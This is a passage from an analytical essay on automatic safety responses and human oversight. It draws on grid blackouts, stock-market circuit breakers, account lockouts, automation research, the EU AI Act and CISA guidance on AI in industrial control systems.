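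Two other prearranged responses interacted badly with the high voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, power oscillated across the European grid. Operators followed an agreed protocol of reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Then, as the system fell apart, automatic load shedding cut off customers to make up for the lost generation. It worked as designed but couldn't help, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that shedding load can make an overvoltage worse.

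The panel concluded that manual switching was too slow for the final 38 seconds, as Albustami and Taha report. The operators had authority over the reactors but not over the plants' own protection, and had no live measure of the gap between the reactive power they requested and what they received, according to pv magazine.

The operators had much more time earlier in the day, but it isn't clear that they used it well. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Control-room software commonly checks the grid's security every five or ten minutes, so people who switch faster than that are acting on outdated information. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and criticism of the grid operator suits them. But the panel also found that operators had disconnected some reactors minutes before the collapse, because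 the oscillations had briefly lowered the voltage. Each of those decisions was probably reasonable at the time.

### China's stock-market circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets, a rule meant to give people time to think by stopping trading when prices moved too far. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7 per cent it would stop for the rest of the day.

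The breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days. On Monday 4 January, the index was down 5 per cent just after 1 p.m. and down 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January, it fell 5 per cent in the first 12 or 13 minutes and was down 7 per cent within a minute or two of the pause ending. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening.

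The usual explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders sell faster as a limit approaches because they fear being unable to sell once it is reached. Suppose a trader means to sell by the end of the day. Let q be the chance that the market closes first, L the loss from being locked in overnight, and G the expected gain from waiting if the market stays open. Selling now is better when

q / (1 − q) > G / L

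If being locked in would cost 2 per cent and waiting would gain 0.5 per cent if the market stays open, the trader should sell once q, the chance of closure, passes 20 per cent. The sale pushes the index closer to the limit and raises q for everyone else. The calculation is the same as for the pressure vessel's limit, but here the traders make it to decide how to respond to the limit itself.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that a circuit breaker could have this effect in theory. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which a breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. The Chinese regulator said that some investors had sped up the fall by trading early as the threshold came near, but that the breaker hadn't been the main cause.

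The Chinese evidence fits this but doesn't prove it. Two days are a small sample, and investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 11 January, with the breaker gone, the index still fell about 5 per cent, though it didn't reach 7. American exchanges have a similar rule with thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. That rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market never reached the second threshold. An industry working group found no significant magnet effect there. The gap between thresholds probably explains an important part of the difference. After a 5 per cent fall, a Chinese trader was only 2 points from being locked in, whereas an American trader after the first halt was 6 points from the next threshold.

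An official deciding whether to close the market would have had the authority and enough time, since a falling index doesn't need a response as quickly as a tank about to burst. But the official might not have done better. Traders would have tried to guess the decision, and a rumour of closure could have set off the same rush to sell. The breaker gave traders 15 minutes to deliberate, as intended, and many of them concluded that they should sell immediately.

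### Lockouts that attackers trigger on purpose

Chinese traders set off the breaker while trying to avoid being caught by it. In computing, someone may set off a safety response on purpose. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords to stop people from guessing, so anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out by typing wrong passwords.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives eBay as an example. The auction site displayed the username of the highest bidder. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords for that account, wait for eBay to lock it, and place a higher bid that the owner couldn't answer. The lockout correctly detected the wrong passwords, but the rival was entering them to lock the owner out, not to get into the account.

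Locking out a whole organisation takes little more effort. If five failures lock an account for half an hour, an attacker can keep 10,000 accounts locked with 50,000 attempts every half hour, or about 28 a second. The same rule works well against password guessing, because it limits a guesser to 240 attempts a day on each account. Whether the rule is a good one depends on which kind of attack occurs, but both produce the same failed logins.

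A person reviewing the eBay lockout might have noticed that it hit the leading bidder just before an auction closed, but they would have had only a minute or two to pick it out from all the lockouts caused by forgotten passwords. A better rule would take much less work than human review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology allows up to 100 consecutive failures on an account in its digital identity guidelines, and suggests ways to keep attackers from locking out the owner, such as increasing the wait before each new attempt. eBay could also have stopped displaying the bidder's username.

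### What a fixed response needs

These cases suggest that a sound fixed response needs a reliable signal, a known safe state, limited interaction with other responses, and no one who gains by triggering it. Each condition is a matter of degree. When one is missing, the average loss from a response that doesn't fit the case goes up, so it takes more cases to make fixing the response in advance worthwhile.

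A signal is more reliable when several independent sensors must agree. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm with probability a and misses a real hazard with probability b, and both are small.

| Rule for firing | False trip | Missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | a | b |
| Both of two sensors | a² | about 2b |
| Any two of three sensors | about 3a² | about 3b² |

Requiring two sensors to agree before the system acts nearly eliminates false activations but doubles missed ones. That would have been much better for MCAS, because a missed activation leaves the pilot with an aircraft that handles slightly oddly near a stall, while a false one can kill everyone on board. Boeing's redesigned version compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.

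The formulas hold only if the sensors fail independently. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position as it climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading because it disagreed with the other two, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

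A safe state is easier to find for a train, which can usually stop, than for an aircraft in flight, which can't. At Chernobyl the safe state was well known, since a reactor with all its rods inserted is shut down, but getting to that state was dangerous. The Soviet designers didn't consider what the rods would do in a state they never expected the reactor to enter. A designer therefore needs a safe path to the safe state from every condition in which the response might trigger, including conditions that the operating rules forbid.

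Interaction is hard to test one unit at a time. Suppose each disconnection causes, on average, r further disconnections. If r stays below 1, a single trip leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

trips on average. That is 2 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the cascade can run until nothing is left to disconnect. The value of r isn't a property of any one plant. It depends on how close the others are to their own limits, so the same settings can be harmless for years and disastrous on a day when the voltage is already high. The pressure vessel has this problem too if it shares a vent pipe with ten others. Each valve may be the right size, but in a site-wide power cut all the vessels may reach their limits together and overload the pipe.

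The last condition concerns people who might trigger the response on purpose. Gas in a vessel has no motive to open the valve, but a bidder can gain by locking out a rival, and a short seller may gain from a halted market. A designer can ask how hard the signal is to imitate and what someone would gain by imitating it. At eBay, entering three wrong passwords was enough to lock out a rival bidder. If someone could gain, making the signal harder to imitate or the response less damaging will often help more than moving the threshold.

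### Better advance decisions or a person in the chain

One could reply that these accidents are evidence for deciding better in advance, not for putting a person back into the chain. The remedies mostly support this. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited it to one activation at a time. Soviet engineers repositioned the rods. People had been too slow in the collapse that the European panel examined, and the panel sensibly asked for more automation. It recommended automatic switching for the reactors, checks on the plants' protection settings and a change from fixed power factor to voltage control.

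People were already involved in several of these failures, so the reply also meets the objection that a person would have caught the error. An operator pressed the button at Chernobyl, and pilots were fighting MCAS in both crashes. Relying on a person is itself a decision made in advance, and it needs evidence like any other. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond was wrong, as was the sensor reading that MCAS used.

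But better advance decisions depend on someone acting on what is known, and several of these flaws were already known. Soviet designers knew of the finding from Ignalina, and Boeing knew of the test pilot's ten-second response. UKERC notes that the Spanish grid operator had identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules when the blackout came. Telling such organisations to decide better will do little unless someone has a duty to revise a fixed response when a warning arrives, and the power to switch it off until it is revised.

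More analysis can find some flaws before an accident reveals them. Albustami and Taha propose software that works out, for each possible next event on a grid, which plants would disconnect and whether any fast action could prevent it. In tests on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time that the protection takes to act. This directly tests whether r is getting dangerous. But the software needs data on each plant's protection settings, and in Spain many settings differed from what the rules required. It can mark a plant whose data are too poor for a safe conclusion, but somebody then has to find out what the settings are.

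The reply is weakest for flaws that nobody has found. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, and again over Spain in 2014, a fixed response acted on a false reading that its designers hadn't allowed for, and the pilots saved the aircraft by switching something off. They needed to notice that the aircraft was doing something it shouldn't, have a switch that stopped it, and have a few minutes in which stopping it still helped. They didn't need to diagnose the fault completely or choose a better response than the machine's. The reactor crew at Chernobyl and the grid operators in Spain didn't have those few minutes once the response had started, and an off switch adds almost nothing to systems like those.

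## What is left for people to do

The Lion Air captain who cut the power to the tail motor was already in the cockpit and could still fly the aircraft by hand. Many automated systems depend on someone like him to watch a process that usually runs itself and step in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that this job is often harder than the one the machine took over.

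### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable. They then ask an operator to check that the automation is working and to take over if it isn't. So someone they didn't trust to run the plant under normal conditions has to handle the abnormal cases, along with any other tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

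Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators move a process from one level to another smoothly and with few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions, and someone who has only watched the process for several years may have become inexperienced again. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called to the panel by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

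Even highly motivated people can also keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so an alarm has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the computer uses more information than a person can, and uses it faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

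Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose a controller keeps a pressurized tank at 8 bar by adding gas whenever the pressure drops. If the tank develops a slow leak, the gauge will still read 8 bar until the supply can't keep up, and the operator will learn of the leak only when it is serious. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously" and watch for unusual changes themselves.

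She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. Inagaki describes a related remedy in which the system hands tasks back to the operator from time to time. But in one experiment, where a tracking task alternated between the person and the machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, switching too often made performance worse.

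### Experiments with more and less automation

Bainbridge argued mostly from practical experience and earlier research on skill and attention. Later researchers tested her concerns by giving people different amounts of automation and then taking it away. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one such experiment, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, a student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred, order the repair, and keep the system steady by hand during the one-minute repair.

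Students worked either unaided or with one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third did both and then carried out the plan once the student confirmed it. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Students who had used the most automated aid had trouble going back to working by hand. But students with each of the three aids sometimes failed to check the diagnosis properly, so keeping the choice of action with a person didn't prevent that problem.

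In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages of the work or did more within a stage. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance improves at every step up in automation and −1 if it gets worse at every step. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over. People with more automation also tended to know less about what the system was doing. The researchers called this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

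The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions (from the second stage to the third). In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. These results suggest that removing people from the decision stage leaves them less able to take over, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, both from Manzey's group. Most participants across the 18 experiments were also students, not professional operators.

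In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers also didn't find the expected effects on workload or on performance when something failed.

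Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The computerised system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and there is no reason why good guidance should make people worse at dealing with a broken valve. They also pointed out that:

- the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure
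- its measure of awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were
- the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect
- with eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference.

In a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and again warned designers that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces was lacking.

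The objection about the valve is the strongest, but it also suggests that both sides may be right. More automation could help people deal with a failure in the plant and leave them worse off when the automation itself fails. A designer then needs to know how common each kind of failure is. Suppose more automation saves a plant 1 unit per shift but adds 500 units to the loss each time the automation fails. The added automation is worthwhile if it fails less than once in 500 shifts. But if Bainbridge is right, the added loss per failure will grow as failures get rarer, because the operators will be more out of practice.

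### Approval, veto, announcement and notice

A designer who wants to keep a person involved in a response has to choose what that person can do. On the ten-level scale of automation, the main choices are approval at level 5, a veto at level 6 and notice afterwards at level 7. In 1998 Inagaki and two colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the machine announces an action before taking it but doesn't allow a veto.

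| Form of control | If the person does nothing | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (5) | The response never fires | Allow it or refuse it |
| Veto (6) | The response fires after a delay | Cancel it before it fires |
| Announcement (6.5) | The response fires after a short warning | Prepare for it |
| Notice (7) | The response fires at once | Reverse it or limit the damage |

As with the pressure vessel, approval and a veto differ mainly when the person does nothing. Suppose an operator ignores one alarm in ten and judges the rest correctly, and that there is time to wait. One alarm in five signals a real hazard, a missed hazard causes a loss of 1,000, and a false trip causes a loss of 10. With approval, an ignored alarm causes a loss only if the hazard is real, so the average loss per alarm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20. With a veto, it causes a loss only if the alarm is false,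 so the average is 0.1 × 0.8 × 10, or 0.8. Approval is better if the loss from a false trip is more than 250.

In general, a veto is better than approval when

p · C_MH > (1 − p) · C_FT

where p is the probability that the alarm is real and C_MH and C_FT are the two costs. This is the same condition under which a machine working alone should fire. So when designers choose between approval and a veto, they are making the same trade-off as when they set a threshold, and a person who is supposed to be in control doesn't spare them from it.

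The example assumes that people who pay attention also check, but often they don't. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar simulator in which the aid sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. In one study 21 per cent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 per cent did. Most of them had skipped some of the information that would have exposed the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to do this, which suggests that training should include failures.

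Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Lorenz and others that seems to favour the veto. One group had an aid that recommended actions, and another had an aid that carried out its plan unless they vetoed it. When the automation later failed completely, the veto group did better at working by hand, apparently because they had spent more time checking the diagnoses. But the veto came with a fixed period for checking, so the two groups were under different time pressure, and practice also had a strong effect. It would be risky to conclude that a veto makes people more careful.

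Notice afterwards is the best choice when delay does a lot of damage and the response is easy to undo. Suppose a company's system raises an alarm when it detects that someone may have stolen an employee's password, and one alarm in five is correct. A thief does £200 of damage a minute, while an employee who is wrongly locked out loses £1 of work a minute. If the system waits five minutes for an analyst to veto the lock, the company loses £200 per alarm on average, even if the analyst cancels every false one. If the system locks the account at once and the analyst takes half an hour to unlock it after a false alarm, the average loss is £24. The result would be different if the employee were a surgeon who needed a patient's records, because a lockout could harm the patient.

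An announcement can be useful even if nobody can veto the action, because people can still protect themselves. A fully automatic defibrillator warns bystanders before it delivers the shock so that they can move away from the patient. A siren ten seconds before the pressure vessel's valve opens could save a maintenance crew at the outlet. Ten seconds is enough time to step aside, though not to work out whether the valve should open. The siren is practical only if the valve's opening can safely be delayed by ten seconds.

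Announcements also reduce what researchers call automation surprises, in which operators can't tell what a machine is doing or why. But an operator can know what a machine is doing and still fail to stop it. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally ordered the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He had the authority to stop the climb. According to Inagaki, he also knew that the autopilot was in this mode, but he didn't follow the right procedure to cancel it and pushed the nose down to land. The computer treated his push as a disturbance and corrected for it, so he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

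### How much the last word is worth

A person who approves every response has the last word, but may have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure that influence with their responsibility-quantification model, or ResQu. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If Z is the action taken and Y is everything the machine has contributed, the person's share is

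share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the action before seeing the machine's recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The person's share is 0 if the recommendation lets the observer predict the action perfectly, and 1 if it does not help at all.

Suppose the vessel's controller recommends opening the valve in half of all cases, and the operator makes the final choice. If the operator accepts 95 per cent of the recommendations to open the valve and 95 per cent of those not to, the operator's share of the decision is 0.29. If both rates rise to 99 per cent, the share falls to 0.08, although the operator's formal authority hasn't changed.

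Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not and leaves the final choice to an operator. They assume an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of its advice. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects, measured in the same way as the separation between safe and hazardous pressure readings. The share is below 20 per cent when the machine's separation is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times as large. If the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because the machine's advice is then of little use.

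An operator with worse information than the machine should usually accept its recommendation, so doing so in these examples isn't a sign of laziness or bias. The operator's share goes up if the operator and the machine's designers value the errors very differently, even when the machine is better at spotting targets. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the share can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. A person may therefore contribute more by disagreeing about how much each error matters than by trying to spot targets better than the sensors.

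The measure is a limited guide to the quality of oversight. An operator who ignored the controller and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, because nobody could predict the action from the recommendation. An operator who overruled it once in 1,000 cases would have a share of about 0.01, even if each override prevented a burst tank. A person with a low share may therefore still be useful, but they usually aren't the cause of what happens, which matters when investigators decide whom to blame. Douer and Meyer warn that keeping a person in the process without real influence can expose them to unjustified liability, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

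Because the model leaves out time, the person's share in it can be exactly the same under approval and veto. To have a significant share, a person needs to add something, such as information the machine doesn't have. The bystander with a defibrillator can see whether somebody is touching the patient, and the vessel's operator may know that a crew is working near the outlet. If an operator has nothing like this to add, it makes sense to look for a different job for them.

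### Stopping automatically and restarting by hand

In many systems, the machine stops the process and a person decides when to start it again. A household circuit breaker cuts the power in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to reset it. A nuclear reactor can shut down automatically, but people have to start it up. Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it.

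Machines are better suited to deciding when to stop a process, and people to deciding when to restart it. Stopping is urgent, and the machine only needs evidence that something may be wrong. Before restarting, people need to know what went wrong and whether they have fixed it, which usually takes a diagnosis. They also have more time, as long as the process is in a safe state. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She thought people could shut a process down themselves if it would stay stable for several minutes while they worked out what was happening.

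An automatic stop gives people time to deliberate, but that time costs money and they may not use it well. Suppose a stopped plant loses 5,000 an hour. If it restarts at once, there is a 2 per cent chance that the fault is still there and will cause a loss of 2 million, so the expected loss is 40,000. It would be worth spending up to eight hours on an investigation that was certain to find the fault. A manager who can see the lost production on a screen but not the 2 per cent chance may want to restart much sooner.

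Many faults on overhead power lines are brief, such as a branch blowing against a wire, so utilities fit devices that automatically restore the current after a moment. Some utilities in California turn this function off in dry, windy weather, because restoring current to a line that has fallen into grass could start a fire. A crew then inspects the line before turning the power back on. People choose the rule for a season or a day, which the device then applies in a fraction of a second.

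### When stopping is dangerous

The pattern works only when stopping is safe. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake on a burning train could trap everyone in a tunnel, so on some trains the driver can override the brake and keep going until the train is out of the tunnel. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, so driverless cars sometimes pull over after a minor collision.

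An automated safety response went badly wrong in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. Stopping was right, but the second movement harmed her because the decision to restart was left to software that had not located her. A person could have taken a minute to find out where she was, though on a fast road, waiting that long in a traffic lane might have been dangerous too.

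Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that someone has to stabilise instead of shutting down. She suggested that when time is short, highly practised manual responses can "buy time" for thinking. If a response needs more actions than a person can carry out in time, the machine should do some of them. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she thought an automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If nobody could build a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

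Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland, mainly for when the pilot can no longer fly. It brings the aircraft to the closest thing it has to a safe state, parked on a runway with the engines off. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can engage by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It selects an airport, flies there, broadcasts by radio what it is about to do, lands and brakes to a stop.

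Garmin Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It flew the plane to an airport near Denver and landed safely.

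Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told AIN that they had chosen to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots could let Autoland do everything, or turn it off and do everything themselves in bad weather.

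If this account is accurate, the automatic response gave the pilots time to deliberate without stopping anything. They didn't have to fly while they thought about the weather and the cabin, and they settled one question, whether to override the system. Engaging by default also makes sense for this hazard because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and a pilot may not notice it happening. If the system waited for approval, the pilot might no longer be able to give it.

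The system was less successful at informing other people. Its recorded voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing in 19 minutes. The control tower told other pilots that the King Air had no radio and cleared it to use any runway. On the emergency frequency, another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask, but after a few calls he heard nothing more. The broadcast was designed for a flight without a working pilot, and it misled the controller about this flight, which had two.

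The evidence for what the pilots decided comes from their employer, which had an interest in showing that they acted properly. In the days after the landing, AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quoted the National Transportation Safety Board as saying it was still collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. One safe landing also can't show whether the pilots would have done as well by hand.

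### Whether the law demands what speed forbids

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons are two of the best-known human oversight rules. Neither requires a person to approve every response, although critics of such rules say that they require a person to control responses that are over before anyone could react.

Article 14 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and resist the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular situation, and to stop the system in a safe state. If a system identifies people remotely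 by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as managing an electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

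Many fast safety responses fall outside Article 14. The Act's introductory text says its definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the pressure vessel's controller isn't an AI system. The same text says components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act also excludes military systems. The charge is more serious for something like a learned controller that disconnects parts of a power grid within a second.

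Nobody could veto that controller's action in time, but Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, and an operator might be able to reconnect the line. The operator could also switch the controller off beforehand in a situation it wasn't built for. It is harder to say whether that is enough if the action is irreversible. The words "appropriate and proportionate" give providers some room, and no court has yet had to decide how much. A plausible reading is that the law requires whatever control the speed of the hazard allows, but someone could reasonably argue that an irreversible action nobody can override isn't under effective oversight.

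The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require them to exercise it just before each shot. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that operators supervise from this approval, including those that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. To qualify, the systems must select equipment such as missiles as targets, not people, and operators must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

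The directive therefore takes account of the problem of speed and moves much of the human judgement earlier. The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system is one example of how this can work. Inagaki lists three of its modes: fully manual, automatic except that an operator has to press the fire button, and fully automatic for threats that leave too little time for that. Someone has to choose the mode, and they usually have more time to make that choice than to respond to an incoming missile.

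Running a system in the wrong mode can kill people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. British investigators found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in the first 30 days of the invasion Patriot units dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

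Those numbers change the best threshold, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The crew couldn't have worked that out in the minute they had, but commanders had days to ask whether Patriot should operate that way. People overseeing the policy can answer this kind of question without having to react faster than a missile, and their oversight might have prevented the deaths more reliably than a better-trained operator.

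Oversight of the policy has to continue after someone approves it, or the policy becomes the unchecked factory setting again. If reviewers check 59 of the system's past responses at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 is wrong. Sampling won't reveal hazards that the system missed, because the log only records responses that fired. Reviewers also need to test the system with simulated hazards to find those. They need the authority to change the threshold or turn the response off, and they have to meet often enough to keep up with changing conditions, so a yearly review would be too infrequent in a war.

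This probably satisfies much of Directive 3000.09, provided that operators can also end an engagement. It satisfies less of Article 14, which requires oversight while the system is in use and the ability to deal with a particular output. A committee that reviews account lockouts every month may improve the rule, but it can't help a nurse locked out of a patient's records tonight. She needs someone on duty who can check who she is and unlock the account. That person has minutes to decide rather than milliseconds, and has information that the system lacked when it locked her out.

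## When a learned system chooses the response

The pressure vessel's valve opens at a set limit of 10 bar, but a machine-learning system has no such limit to look up. Its developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rule that links a situation to a response, and nobody knows for certain how the system will respond to situations unlike the examples. The developers can show the training objective and test results, but they never decided what the response should be for each type of case.

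### Learned detectors and learned choosers

Suppose the plant replaces the tank's limit with a model that uses pressure, temperature and vibration to estimate the probability that the tank is about to burst. If the estimate reaches 5 per cent, the valve opens. This model is a learned detector. Training determined which readings the model treats as dangerous, but an engineer chose the threshold and the response. A learned chooser would also select the response, such as opening the valve, cutting the heater or calling an operator.

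| | Fixed limit | Learned detector | Learned chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settles when to respond | The engineer's limit | Training, plus the engineer's threshold | Training |
| What settles the response | The engineer | The engineer | Training, within the options the engineer allows |
| What the engineer can show afterwards | The rule | The threshold, the action and test results | The objective, the options and test results |

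According to the relocation argument, automation moves the decision to whoever specified the conditions for the response. The engineer specified a condition for the learned detector, but nobody can tell from "5 per cent" which readings will meet it. The model might have learned from tanks in a warm country, where strong vibration at a low temperature occurred only just before a burst. If the valve then opens on a cold morning in Norway, nobody decided that it should open in cold weather. The engineer decided to trust this model's score and accepted the error rates it had shown in tests. That is a decision to take a risk, much like the one Leveringhaus attributes to people who deploy an autonomous weapon.

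When a learned system chooses the response, the engineer decides even less in advance, because nobody can predict which of the three remedies the system will pick. The engineer still chooses the objective and the list of options, and a shorter list leaves less for training to determine. If the valve is the only option, the system is again only a detector.

Testing can't fully replace a rule that people can read. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses fewer than one hazard in 100, the engineer would need to test it on about 300 hazards without a single miss. Hardly any plant has had that many near-bursts, so most of the tests would be simulations, which include only the hazards somebody thought of. The results would also apply only while conditions resembled those in the tests. If the plant starts storing a different gas, a 10 bar limit may become the wrong limit, but everyone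 will still know what the valve will do, whereas they may not know what the learned detector will do.

The relocation argument is therefore reasonably strong when a learned detector triggers a fixed action, because people chose the action, even if they only partly chose when it happens. It is much weaker when a learned system chooses the action, because people chose only the range of possible actions.

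### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

Factories, power grids and waterworks depend on operational technology, meaning computer systems that sense or control physical equipment. In December 2025, nine agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in these systems. The agencies are from the United States, Australia and five other countries.

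The guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary, and "almost certainly" is weaker than a ban. The phrase "AI such as" also leaves it unclear which other kinds of AI the agencies meant.

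CISA's guidance probably isn't referring to every learned detector. It notes without objection that some modern controllers run small predictive models to spot anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. It says language models are found mostly in business networks, away from the machinery. It also lists "decisions made by AI developers" among the possible sources of safety risk, which fits the relocation argument well.

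The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Keeping a person in the loop is hard for the pressure vessel, whose operator has 49 seconds. But the agencies also want plants to be able to fall back on conventional automation, which suggests keeping the 10 bar trip and using the learned detector only to warn the operator earlier. If the detector picks up a developing fault 15 minutes before the pressure reaches 10 bar, the operator has time to deliberate, and if it detects nothing, the trip works as before. A learned system that can't block the fixed response does less damage when it is wrong, though operators could still learn to ignore it if it often gives false warnings.

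AI can also influence a response that contains no AI if engineers use a language model to list the hazards the response should cover. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI-written list spend most of their effort checking it and too little looking for what it left out. Suppose an engineer alone would find 70 per cent of the hazards and the AI finds 50 per cent. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, together they find 85 per cent. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and then finds only 30 per cent of what is missing, the total is 65 per cent, less than the engineer would find alone. These figures are invented and Siddique's argument is theoretical, but engineers can easily guard against the problem by writing their own list before looking at the AI's.

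### Five properties of an action

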